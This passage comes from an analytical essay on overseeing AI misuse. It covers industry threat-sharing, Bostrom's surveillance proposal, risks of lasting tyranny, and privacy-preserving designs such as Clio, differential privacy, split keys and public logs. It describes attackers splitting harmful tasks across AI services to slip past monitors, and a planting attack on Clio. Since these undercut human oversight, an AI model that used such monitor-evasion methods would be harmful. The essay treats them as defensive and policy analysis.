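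The same question could arise for AI agents that people run on their own computers, where no deployer can watch them. A rule requiring every computer to check its agents' actions against an official list would cover these agents, but it would also mean monitoring the computers of people who have never used a deployer's service.

### What AI developers tell one another

AI companies have started to share information about misuse. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement under which members exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that very few details of how the agreement works are public. GIFCT has its faults, but it is more open than this because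 it publishes its criteria and entry counts.

Some sharing happens outside the forum. When Anthropic exposed the companies that were copying Claude, it said it was giving technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities.

GIFCT's database relies on a terrorist video staying much the same when somebody reposts it. AI developers can't use the same approach, because people can reword a dangerous request in endless ways, and the requests in a distributed attack look harmless anyway. Developers therefore have to share either descriptions of attack methods or details of the accounts involved.

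Companies already exchange account information, web links and signs of suspicious behaviour through Lantern, a programme for protecting children online. The Tech Coalition, an industry group with 60 members, runs the programme. Its *2025 Transparency report* records more than 2 million of these signals by the end of 2025. That year, the signals led to action against 31,504 accounts. About 5,000 of the signals shared in 2025 concerned AI, 17 times as many as in 2024, according to the Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025*.

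| What companies share | Does it point to a person? | What can the recipient check? |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a known video | No | The matching video on its own service |
| Description of a method of attack | Usually not | Whether the method works on its own models |
| Account details, as in Lantern | Often | What that account has done on its own service |

Lantern can link a predator's accounts on a game and a messaging app, which a list of hashes cannot. To do this, companies share information about particular users with one another. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that publicising the programme could lead governments to press its members for user data. If GIFCT faced such a demand, it could truthfully reply that it has no user data.

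### A sharing centre and an antitrust exemption

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information-sharing centre for AI security threats, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks already have a similar centre for cyberattacks. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security, and sharing information about threats and incidents came second in importance. In August 2026 more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, signed an open letter asking governments to share threat intelligence. MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft urge govts to boost defenses against AI cyber attacks* (2026) reports that the signatories also called for AI agents to be traceable.

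One obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If three AI companies agreed to refuse the same customer, a court might view the agreement as safety work or as an illegal boycott. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can discourage useful cooperation. In 2024, US regulators withdrew their guidelines on when competitors may collaborate. Anthropic has asked for new guidance on safety work, and Felstead suggests either guidance or a law protecting specified kinds of cooperation.

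In 2015, Congress let companies exchange technical signs of a cyberattack without breaking antitrust law, but required them to first remove personal information they knew was unrelated to the threat. An exemption for AI misuse could follow the same pattern, but the requirement to remove personal information would be harder to meet. The sign of a malicious software attack is often a piece of code, while the sign of a distributed attack on an AI service may be that certain accounts belong to the same person.

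The exemption would also need a narrow definition of misuse. AI companies want to stop people from building weapons and rivals from copying their models. Weapon-building and copying can both involve fake accounts and large numbers of requests, so companies could use the same shared list against both. If a start-up lost access to every leading model because one company suspected it of copying, the list would be protecting that company's market position. A law could let companies share information about threats to life and serious cyberattacks, and leave commercial disputes to the courts.

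### Whether the same problems would return

Most of the problems with shared blocklists would probably be worse for AI. GIFCT's main safeguard is that the second platform can look at the video and disagree. Suppose OpenAI warned Google about a customer who had spread an attack over several services. Google might find only a few ordinary questions about chemistry or network security in its own records. It could ignore the warning, which would defeat the purpose of sharing, or trust OpenAI's judgement. In the formula for wrongful removals, $r$ would be close to zero.

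Google could also ask OpenAI for the customer's conversations and judge for itself. That would reduce mistakes, but each investigation would bring the two companies closer to a global view. Techniques for comparing records without revealing them might help, but someone would still have to read the conversations to decide whether the suspicion was justified.

The penalty would also be heavier, because a shared warning about an account could cut a person off from the service, while a match in GIFCT's database usually means a user loses one post. Nearly all prominent agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so if all three companies acted on the same warning, they could shut someone out of most of the market. Security consultants and virus researchers would be most at risk, because monitors are already more likely to flag them by mistake.

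AI developers could avoid part of this problem by freely sharing methods of attack with each other but rarely sharing account details. If OpenAI discovers that users are splitting up a hacking task in a new way, it can describe the pattern to Google without naming anyone, and Google can search its own records for it. This would not catch a person who did half the task on each service. In those cases, a company could send the other a warning with account details and an expiry date, but only if it believed that lives or essential services were at risk. The recipient could then restrict the dangerous requests and keep the rest of the account open while an independent reviewer with access to both companies' evidence heard any appeal.

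## Bostrom's proposal for universal surveillance and the risk of lasting tyranny

If a shared blocklist misses a terrorist video, platforms can still remove the video the next day. But in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers technologies that could kill a large share of humanity if the authorities missed a single user. He argues that stopping every such user might require constant surveillance of everyone on Earth. This is the argument for a global view at its largest scale, covering people directly as well as their AI agents.

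### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy, and nobody can uninvent a technology.

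Nuclear weapons are an example of what he means by luck. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If anyone could instead have caused a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass, scientists could not have kept the method secret forever, and governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Some people would have used the method for revenge, extortion or ideology, or just to see what happened.

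Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will eventually become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

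Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

| Type of vulnerability | What goes wrong | Example | Would watching individuals help? |
|---|---|---|---|
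| 0 | Well-meaning people use a technology with a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Hardly, since nobody intends any harm |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Yes |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by causing mass destruction | A nuclear strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | Not much, and it might make war more likely |
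| 2b | Many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster | A far worse version of global warming | Sometimes |

Bostrom's case for universal surveillance rests mainly on Type 1, where one person acting alone could do enormous damage before anyone could respond. Type 2b, where many actors' small harms add up to damage on the scale of a civilisation, gives less reason for surveillance. Greenhouse gases, for example, take time to build up, and a state can punish polluters afterwards even if a few escape. Getting every state to act is harder.

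Bostrom considers other remedies inadequate. Ending all research would be almost impossible, and the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Persuading half of the apocalyptic residual to change their minds might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because some technologies would need only one malicious user to cause devastation. The remaining option is policing that stops practically every attempt, combined with global governance strong enough to make every state adopt it. A country that refused because its constitution protected privacy would endanger all the others.

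### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag." The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only where other sensors monitor them.

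Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year, but the system might save money overall by preventing ordinary crime.

The number of staff needed would depend on how often the AI raised false alarms. If it wrongly flagged each person once a year, there would be about 22 million alerts a day. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them would take roughly 230,000 officers working eight-hour shifts. That is about two and a half times the Stasi's full-time staff, for a population nearly 500 times as large as East Germany's.

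The design includes some safeguards. Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces and names until they were needed for an investigation, and both AI and people would watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom also suggests sending an anonymised clip to 100 random citizens, and passing it to the authorities only if at least ten of them thought it deserved investigation. The system could also require permission from several independent parties to operate. He sees no fundamental barrier to such a design, but says its chances in practice need more study. Even if it worked, other governments might copy the surveillance and leave out the safeguards.

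Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and pressure people into bland conformity, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. He adds that even an unused system would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He therefore presents his argument as a pro tanto reason for more surveillance, one that other considerations could outweigh.

Some critics have missed this. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* described the panopticon as a "one-size-fits-all antidote", and its author admitted to sloppy wording after a reader objected. In its guide *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours also considers it a mistake to portray Bostrom as advocating a global surveillance state.

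### The case for building it early

Bostrom argues that if governments wait until a black ball appears before building a surveillance system, it could be too late. A reliable system would take years to build, while a blogger could explain how to misuse a new biology paper within days of its publication. Governments may also fail to cooperate in time. They have understood the danger of nuclear war for decades and still have not eliminated nuclear weapons.

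One compromise is to build the system but leave most of its powers unused until an emergency. Bostrom adds that a careful project begun in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny, because it could pre-empt a cruder one begun in a panic. He thinks that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The possibility of pre-empting a cruder system is probably the best argument for early centralisation, since it requires little trust in governments, only the assumption that they would behave worse in a crisis.

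Huemer (2020) makes a blunter case, summed up in the heading "Freedom + Technology = Existential Risk". He argues that people ignore dangers that don't look imminent, and that one of these will eventually kill everyone. However, one of his examples is the US president's legal authority to launch a nuclear first strike at any time. That danger comes from giving one person too much power, and surveillance of everyone else would not reduce it.

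### How many people would try

Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. If the true figure were one in a billion, there would be eight. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* replies that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that continued technological progress is not guaranteed.

The difference matters greatly for household nuclear bombs, since eight people would probably destroy at most eight cities, while thousands could bring down civilisation. It matters less for a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release.

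The number also determines how reliable the surveillance must be. If $N$ people attempt an attack, and the system stops each one independently with probability $q$, the chance that it stops them all is

$$q^N$$

A system with a 99% chance of stopping each of eight attackers has about a 92% chance of stopping them all. To have a 90% chance of stopping all of 8,000 attackers, it could miss no more than about one in 76,000.

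No monitor described so far comes close. Brown and colleagues' pooled monitor caught about 66% of simulated attack campaigns in its harder test, and at that rate it would have less than a 4% chance of stopping all eight attackers. The comparison is loose, because a camera may detect weapon assembly more easily than a language model detects a disguised hacking task. But a system that stopped two thirds of attackers would save many cities from household bombs while doing very little against the pathogen. It would also give the government about as much power over everybody else as a perfect system would.

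### How a tyranny could become permanent

The economist Bryan Caplan examined the opposite danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a summary for Econlib (2005), he says the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan asks whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or just luck.

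His answer is that such regimes are most vulnerable when a new leader takes over, because the successor may not share the old one's convictions. A regime could try to prevent this by shielding its future leaders from foreign ideas. But a country that isolates itself falls dangerously behind its freer rivals, so it has to let some of those ideas in. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, so it could keep such ideas out. As the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* stresses, people also could not "vote with their feet" against a world government by moving elsewhere.

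The two great dangers Caplan names are movement towards world government and any technology that solves the problem of succession. 80,000 Hours thinks advanced AI might be such a technology. A dictator could put an AI system in charge of the army and the surveillance network, with orders to pursue the same goals after the dictator's death. Error-correcting software and multiple copies of the system could keep those goals from changing. Past regimes fell to foreign enemies, internal resistance or failed successions. Effective global governance would remove the foreign enemies, universal surveillance would make resistance much harder, and AI could solve the problem of succession.

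In a later post for Econlib (2008), Caplan warns that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the rationale for world government. He says that of the other catastrophes in the book, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. His advice to do less depends as much on his low estimate of those risks as on his fear of tyranny. Someone who accepted his views on succession but expected engineered pandemics could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

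### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. According to 80,000 Hours, he lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if the number fell to one. 80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 0.3% chance of stable totalitarianism over the next century, which it gets by multiplying a 25% chance that the technology will exist, a 25% chance that someone will try to use it and a 5% chance that they will succeed.

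*The Time of Perils* (2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of human extinction or irreversible social collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, it would reach 84% over a thousand years. The table converts every estimate to a risk per century, assuming that each risk is constant, because it would be misleading to compare the 84% with the 0.3%, or Ord's estimate for a century with Caplan's for a millennium.

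| Estimate | As published | Per century |
|---|---|---|
| Ord: extinction or irreversible collapse | 1 in 6 this century | 16.7% |
| Caplan: lasting world tyranny | 5% in 1,000 years | 0.5% |
| Caplan: the same, if only one country remains | 25% in 1,000 years | 2.8% |
| Caplan: the same, if the number of countries doesn't fall | 0.1% in 1,000 years | 0.01% |
| 80,000 Hours: stable totalitarianism | 0.3% over a century | 0.3% |

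Caplan's overall estimate and 80,000 Hours' are closer than they look, though they don't measure exactly the same thing. All these figures are informed guesses, since nobody has observed human extinction or a lasting world tyranny.

Let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be the risk of catastrophe without and with a pooled surveillance system, and let $T_0$ and $T_1$ be the risk of lasting tyranny without and with it. $H_C$ and $H_T$ are the harms that each would do. Pooling is worth it only if

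$$(C_0 - C_1)\,H_C > (T_1 - T_0)\,H_T$$

Suppose the system comes with a world government, raising the risk of tyranny from 0.01% to 2.8% per century, and suppose the two harms are equally bad. The answer then depends on how much the system reduces the risk Ord estimates.

| | First set of numbers | Second set of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of catastrophe risk removed | One third | One tenth |
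| Catastrophe risk removed | 5.6 percentage points | 1.7 percentage points |
| Tyranny risk added | 2.8 percentage points | 2.8 percentage points |
| Is pooling worth it? | Yes | No |

The answer changes when the share removed is about 17%. Nobody knows whether surveillance would remove that much, because it would do little about accidents or wars between states.

The harms are just as uncertain. If a lasting tyranny were more than about twice as bad as the catastrophe, pooling would fail on the first set of numbers too. A ratio that high is hard to believe if the catastrophe is extinction, but easier to believe if it meets only Bostrom's lower standard, because a world that had lost 15% of its people could recover.

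The figure for added tyranny may also be too high. Caplan estimated how likely tyranny would be if only one country remained, which includes cases where a tyrant had conquered all the others. A peaceful union would probably be less dangerous. If it added only half as much risk, or 1.4 points, pooling would be worth it even with the second set of numbers. And if Bostrom is right that an early, careful system would prevent a worse one, it could lower the risk of tyranny.

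Governments can choose partial surveillance, so comparing only no surveillance with total surveillance can give the wrong answer. Suppose that monitoring orders for synthetic DNA removed 2 points of catastrophe risk and added 0.1 points of tyranny risk, and that extending surveillance to everyone removed 1 more point and added 2.7. If catastrophe and tyranny were equally harmful, the whole programme would pass the test, because it would remove 3 points of risk and add 2.8. But the extension would fail on its own, because it would add more risk than it removed, so the government should stop after monitoring the DNA orders.

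Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody would need their own synthesis machine, and certain laboratories could check their staff's backgrounds. He warns that such measures would cover only some dangers and might work only for a while.

### A single Western AGI project

A similar debate concerns who should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Some plans would merge the leading Western efforts into one project. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, compares this with leaving several companies to compete.

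Competing companies have reason to release models before they are safe. A single project would remove that pressure, and by combining all the West's computing power it might gain a larger lead over China. That lead would give it time to pause when its models became dangerous. It would also have fewer security systems to defend and better access to government help, so criminals and foreign spies might find it harder to steal the models.

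Forethought accepts much of this but doubts that a merger would bring large benefits. China might merge its own projects and try harder to steal the West's models. Governments could instead regulate several companies and require strict security. A merger would also remove rivals with the expertise and motive to expose misconduct, bring the remaining project closer to the government, and reduce the public's access to advanced AI. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

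That conclusion also depends partly on the researchers' guess that the risk of disaster from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, is below 10%. If having only one project would halve this risk, someone who put it at 5% would expect a reduction of 2.5 percentage points. Someone who put it at 40% would expect a reduction of 20 points, and might accept a considerable risk of dictatorship in return. Forethought also acknowledges that it may be overestimating governments' ability to regulate several companies, or China's ability to respond. If it is overestimating either, the case for one project becomes much stronger.

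A government could also centralise only part of the work. Forethought suggests one project could train and safety-test the basic models, then share them with several companies that would adapt them and sell access. Alternatively, companies could compete but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The second arrangement gives one body a veto over dangerous projects without giving it the most powerful AI.

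Power could become concentrated even without a merger. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of such organisations have to persuade people that the work is at least acceptable. With enough capable AI, a small group could do work on that scale without persuading anyone, and a company far ahead of its competitors could do so even if nobody had planned to centralise anything. 80,000 Hours also lists the main counter-argument, that concentrating power might reduce other risks from AI.

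### AI and the economics of central control

Central control has often been inefficient as well as dangerous. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is local. A shopkeeper knows what the neighbours like to buy but may not be able to put it into words, let alone send it to a planner in time.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection because it turns more local knowledge into data that a head office can copy, and because it can process far more data than any human manager. They give the example of Walmart, whose head office can use sales records to learn things that once only a local shopkeeper knew.

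Their model asks who should own a business's assets, such as a chain's cafés. A café manager can put effort into learning local tastes, and will put in more if it pays. Let $v$ be the value of a little extra effort when the manager works with head office. If head office owns all the cafés, it can coordinate them, which multiplies $v$ by $\lambda$. If the manager owns the café, head office can't do this, but the manager could still earn a share $\alpha$ of $v$ by working alone. Under the model's rule for dividing profits, the manager has more reason to make an effort under central ownership if

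$$\frac{\lambda v}{6} > \frac{v}{6} + \frac{\alpha v}{2}, \quad \text{or} \quad \lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

If a manager working alone could earn 20% of the value, central ownership would be better whenever coordination raised the value of effort by more than 60%. A manager who could earn nothing alone would do better under central ownership if coordination brought any gain. But if only the manager can hold the local knowledge, local ownership is better in the model, as Hayek would have expected. AI that copies this knowledge to head office removes the advantage of local ownership.

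The model describes a firm, which can lose customers to a competitor if it centralises too much, but people could not leave a world government for a competitor. The model also measures economic output but leaves out freedom and safety, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power.

Their argument weakens one of Caplan's reasons for hope. He expected free countries to put pressure on totalitarian ones partly because isolated, tightly controlled societies fall behind. If AI let a dictatorship run its economy as well as its rivals, it could shield its future leaders from foreign ideas with much less economic harm. The risk of a lasting tyranny would then be higher than Caplan's 0.1%, even if the world kept all its separate countries and never built a panopticon.

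## Designs that divide the view among several parties

Bostrom suggested that a surveillance system could require permission from several independent parties before it would operate. Cryptographers know how to enforce such a requirement, and engineers have other ways to learn from many people's records without giving one party all of them. These designs would leave less for a government, a thief or an ambitious executive to take over, but most of them also let some distributed harm go unnoticed.

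### Summaries without individual records

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn how people use Claude without having its staff read their conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A small language model summarizes each conversation in a sample, leaving out names and other identifying details. Clio turns the summaries into vectors and groups the similar ones, much as Brown and colleagues' monitor does. It then discards every group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A larger model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. An analyst might learn that many people ask about traffic planning, but not who they are or what they wrote.

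In a test on 5,000 real conversations, an automated checker found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. Clio costs roughly $49 per 100,000 conversations.

It has also caught distributed harm. In one large group of requests, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found that they were working together and removed them.

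However, Anthropic runs Clio differently for safety work. It switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. The reason is easy to see with some assumed numbers. Suppose Clio samples 250,000 conversations out of 100 million, or 0.25%, and discards groups of fewer than 50. To contribute 50 conversations to the sample on average, a campaign would need

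$$\frac{50}{0.0025} = 20{,}000 \text{ conversations}$$

The companies that copied Claude through millions of exchanges could easily exceed that. An attack spread over 400 conversations would contribute about one conversation, which Clio would discard to protect the writer's privacy.

Removing the minimum has limited benefit. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. They also keep the number of groups secret, because an attacker could use it to estimate how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. This reason is fair, but the secrecy also stops outsiders from calculating what Clio misses.

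Anthropic (2026) has since extended the approach in its economic research. It now samples conversations every day instead of taking seven-day samples. It also linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to samples of their own sessions, using what it calls privacy-preserving methods. A system that publishes only summaries can therefore still link one person's records internally.

Anthropic (2026) also let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design their own studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only descriptions of groups of conversations and the size of each group, and Anthropic's staff reviewed every description first. This gives outsiders some independence without giving them a global view, but it makes mistakes harder to find, because the researchers can't read the conversations to check whether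 a badly worded question has sorted them into misleading groups.

### How summaries can leak, and a stronger guarantee

Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. The specialists could not identify any users, but they did link one group to a popular open-source tool, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially in future studies, which should protect users better but will hide more small groups from researchers.

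In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had more success attacking a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. They added invented medical conversations to real chats from a public dataset, then planted other conversations designed to be grouped with a target's. A minimum group size does not protect the target if the attacker wrote every other conversation in the group. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the histories they named were almost always correct.

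Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an outsider would not know a study's dates and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this makes users' privacy depend on how hard it is to plant many conversations, which malicious groups reportedly do already. With the 0.25% sample above, an attacker would have to plant nearly 20,000 conversations to get 49 into the study, and the target's own conversation would still have only a one in 400 chance of being included. The attack would therefore be a poor way to learn about one chosen person, but operators with thousands of fraudulent accounts have already shown that they can produce that many conversations.

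Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on what an attacker plants. Let $M$ be a method of producing summaries, $D$ and $D'$ two sets of conversations that differ by a single conversation, and $S$ any set of possible results. The method is differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much one conversation can change the chance of any result, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is negligible, a result that had a 1% chance without that conversation has at most about a 1.1% chance with it.

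*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of Clio with this guarantee. The system adds random noise to each group's size and skips the group if the result is below a threshold. A language model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the group's description receives only the most common keywords, not the conversations. If the list has no word for a new kind of attack, the description will miss it.

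Liu and colleagues' guarantee covers one conversation and weakens for people who have many. For $m$ conversations, the limit on how many times likelier any result can become grows from $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{m\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, ten conversations could raise a 1% chance to at most 2.7%, while for 50 the limit is too loose to protect anyone. An attacker's ten-conversation campaign could raise the chance of an alert by no more than the same factor, however good the software, because a method that reliably exposed the attacker's ten conversations would also expose a patient's.

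Counting combinations of attributes is another difficulty. *SHIP* (2026), which compares five methods with formal guarantees, notes that existing work mostly counts one attribute at a time. An overseer might learn how many conversations concerned network security and how many took place at night, but not how many network security conversations took place at night.

### Records that several custodians must open

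An investigator can't learn from summaries what a particular agent did, so somebody has to keep the agent's logs. The overseer can lock them so that no one can open them alone. A custodian is a party that holds records, or part of the key to them, and must agree before anyone uses them. The Clipper chip had two custodians, and investigators needed both to agree.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a key among $n$ custodians so that any $k$ of them can recover it, while $k-1$ learn nothing about it. For example, if the key is the number 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it, the key can be encoded in the line $y = 7 + 3x$, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. The custodians receive the line's heights at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key. A single point reveals nothing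 about the key, because a line through it can cross the axis at any height. Requiring three custodians takes a parabola, which three points determine. Real systems apply the same idea to very large numbers.

A deployer could encrypt each log as its agents work and give shares of the key to, for example, a court, a data protection regulator, a university, a civil-liberties group and an auditor. With some encryption methods, these custodians can open one record without assembling the whole key, so agreeing to one request doesn't expose the other records.

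Shared keys weaken detection considerably, because an overseer can't search locked records for a pattern nobody suspects yet. Brown and colleagues' monitor would have to keep some data unlocked. Shared keys therefore suit investigations that begin after an alarm. They also don't protect against a deployer that secretly keeps a second copy of the text, which it has to process to run the agent.

How well the lock resists capture depends on whether the custodians fail separately. Suppose a government that wants the records has a 10% chance of capturing each of five custodians, independently of the others. If the lock needs three, the chance that the government gets enough of them is

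$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, 0.1^{i}\, 0.9^{5-i} \approx 0.0086$$

or 0.86%. Now add a 5% chance of one event that captures all five, such as an emergency law or a flaw in software that they all use. The total becomes

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.0086 \approx 0.058$$

or about 5.8%, nearly seven times as high.

Custodians can also wrongly refuse a request. The table shows both risks for different locks, assuming each custodian has a 10% chance of rejecting a justified request or losing its share.

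| Custodians needed, out of five | Captured, if independent | Captured, with the 5% shared event | Justified request fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 44% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 12.7% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 5.8% | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |

Going from three custodians to four lowers the risk of capture by less than one percentage point once the shared event is included, but makes a wrongful refusal more than nine times as likely. The overseer would do better to choose custodians from several countries, with different software and sources of funding, which might reduce the 5% chance of the shared event.

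Even experts can lose their shares. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an election in which all three trustees had to help decrypt the result. One of them lost his key, so the association had to hold the vote again, this time requiring only two of the three trustees.

### A formal test of shared responsibility

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) proposes a stricter test than counting custodians. In its model, several agents make decisions in turn, and some sequences of decisions end in harm. An agent is responsible for a harm if, at some point in the sequence, it could have prevented the harm whatever the others did. An arrangement has "peer k-oversight" if every possible harm has at least $k$ agents responsible for it.

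Their example has six factories and three lakes. Each factory has to dump its waste into one of two of these lakes, and the fish in a lake die if four factories choose it. One AI agent decides for the first three factories and another for the last three. Either agent can save the fish by sending one factory's waste to each lake, because the other agent can then add waste from at most two factories to any lake. Both agents are therefore responsible if any fish die, but neither can kill them alone.

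If a lock needs any three of five custodians to open a record, one custodian's refusal can't guarantee that the record stays closed. Suppose three custodians wrongly agree to open it. Had one of them refused, one of the other two custodians could still have agreed, so each of the three can truthfully say that refusing might have made no difference. A lock that needs all three of its custodians avoids this problem because each has a veto. But if each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, about 27% of justified requests will fail.

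Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of the decisions gives $k$-oversight, some division among only $k$ agents does too, and they give an efficient procedure for finding one. By this measure, having more than $k$ custodians adds nothing. But the measure leaves out how likely the agents are to fail together, so two AI overseers count as two even if both run on the same corrupted model. The theorem also assumes that agents know which outcomes are harmful, and a custodian who can't tell an honest request from a dishonest one has little idea when to use its veto.

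### Public logs that watch the overseer

Many organisations issue certificates for websites, and each can issue one for any site in the world. In 2011 an intruder broke into one of these issuers, the Dutch company DigiNotar, and created more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Somebody used it to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not tell the public. The news came out in late August, after an Iranian user reported a warning from the Chrome browser. DigiNotar was bankrupt within weeks.

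Engineers at Google responded by designing Certificate Transparency. Issuers submit new certificates to public logs, and each log's operator returns a signed promise to include them. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack this promise. A company can search the logs for certificates in its own name that it never requested. Google did this in 2015 and found one that Symantec, then a leading issuer, had created for google.com without permission.

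The logs also let outsiders check that the operator hasn't altered or removed an entry. A computer calculates a hash of every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level. The checker combines them and compares the result with the published root. Each level halves the number of hashes, so for $n$ entries the proof needs about

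$$\log_2 n$$

hashes, or 20 for a million entries. With a simple chain of hashes, checking an early entry against the latest fingerprint would mean going through every later entry. An operator could still cheat by showing different roots to different people, so outsiders need to compare the roots they receive.

An overseer could log its searches of agents' records in much the same way, so that nobody could delete an entry unnoticed. Each entry might give the time, the legal grounds, the number of records returned and a code for the officer. The search terms would have to stay secret, since publishing them would warn suspects and embarrass innocent people. The overseer could instead publish a hash of the terms combined with a random number, which would be included to stop anyone from guessing a name and testing it against the hash. An inspector could later demand the terms and check them against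 the hash.

Searches are harder to check than certificates. Google knows which certificates it requested, but the public doesn't know which searches an officer had good reason to make. An inspector with access to the details would have to judge them, perhaps from a random sample. If 1% of searches were improper and the inspector could recognise them, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one in 1,000 were improper, the chance would fall to 26%, so an officer who looked up one former partner would probably escape detection.

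Browsers also enforce the rule by rejecting unlogged certificates, and a search needs a similar check. Custodians could refuse to open any record until they had proof that the request was in the log. That would not stop an officer who already had an unlocked copy of the data.

Unlike the other designs, a public log barely weakens detection, because it leaves the overseer's view intact. A sudden rise in searches might alert a careful criminal, but the overseer could publish the counts a few weeks late. Because the overseer keeps its view, the log offers no protection if the overseer is willing to abuse that view openly.

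### Matching records without pooling them

When an attacker divides work between two AI companies, each company's records may show too little to justify a warning. Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries that are on both their lists without revealing the rest. The companies could use it to look for payment cards that both had marked as suspicious.

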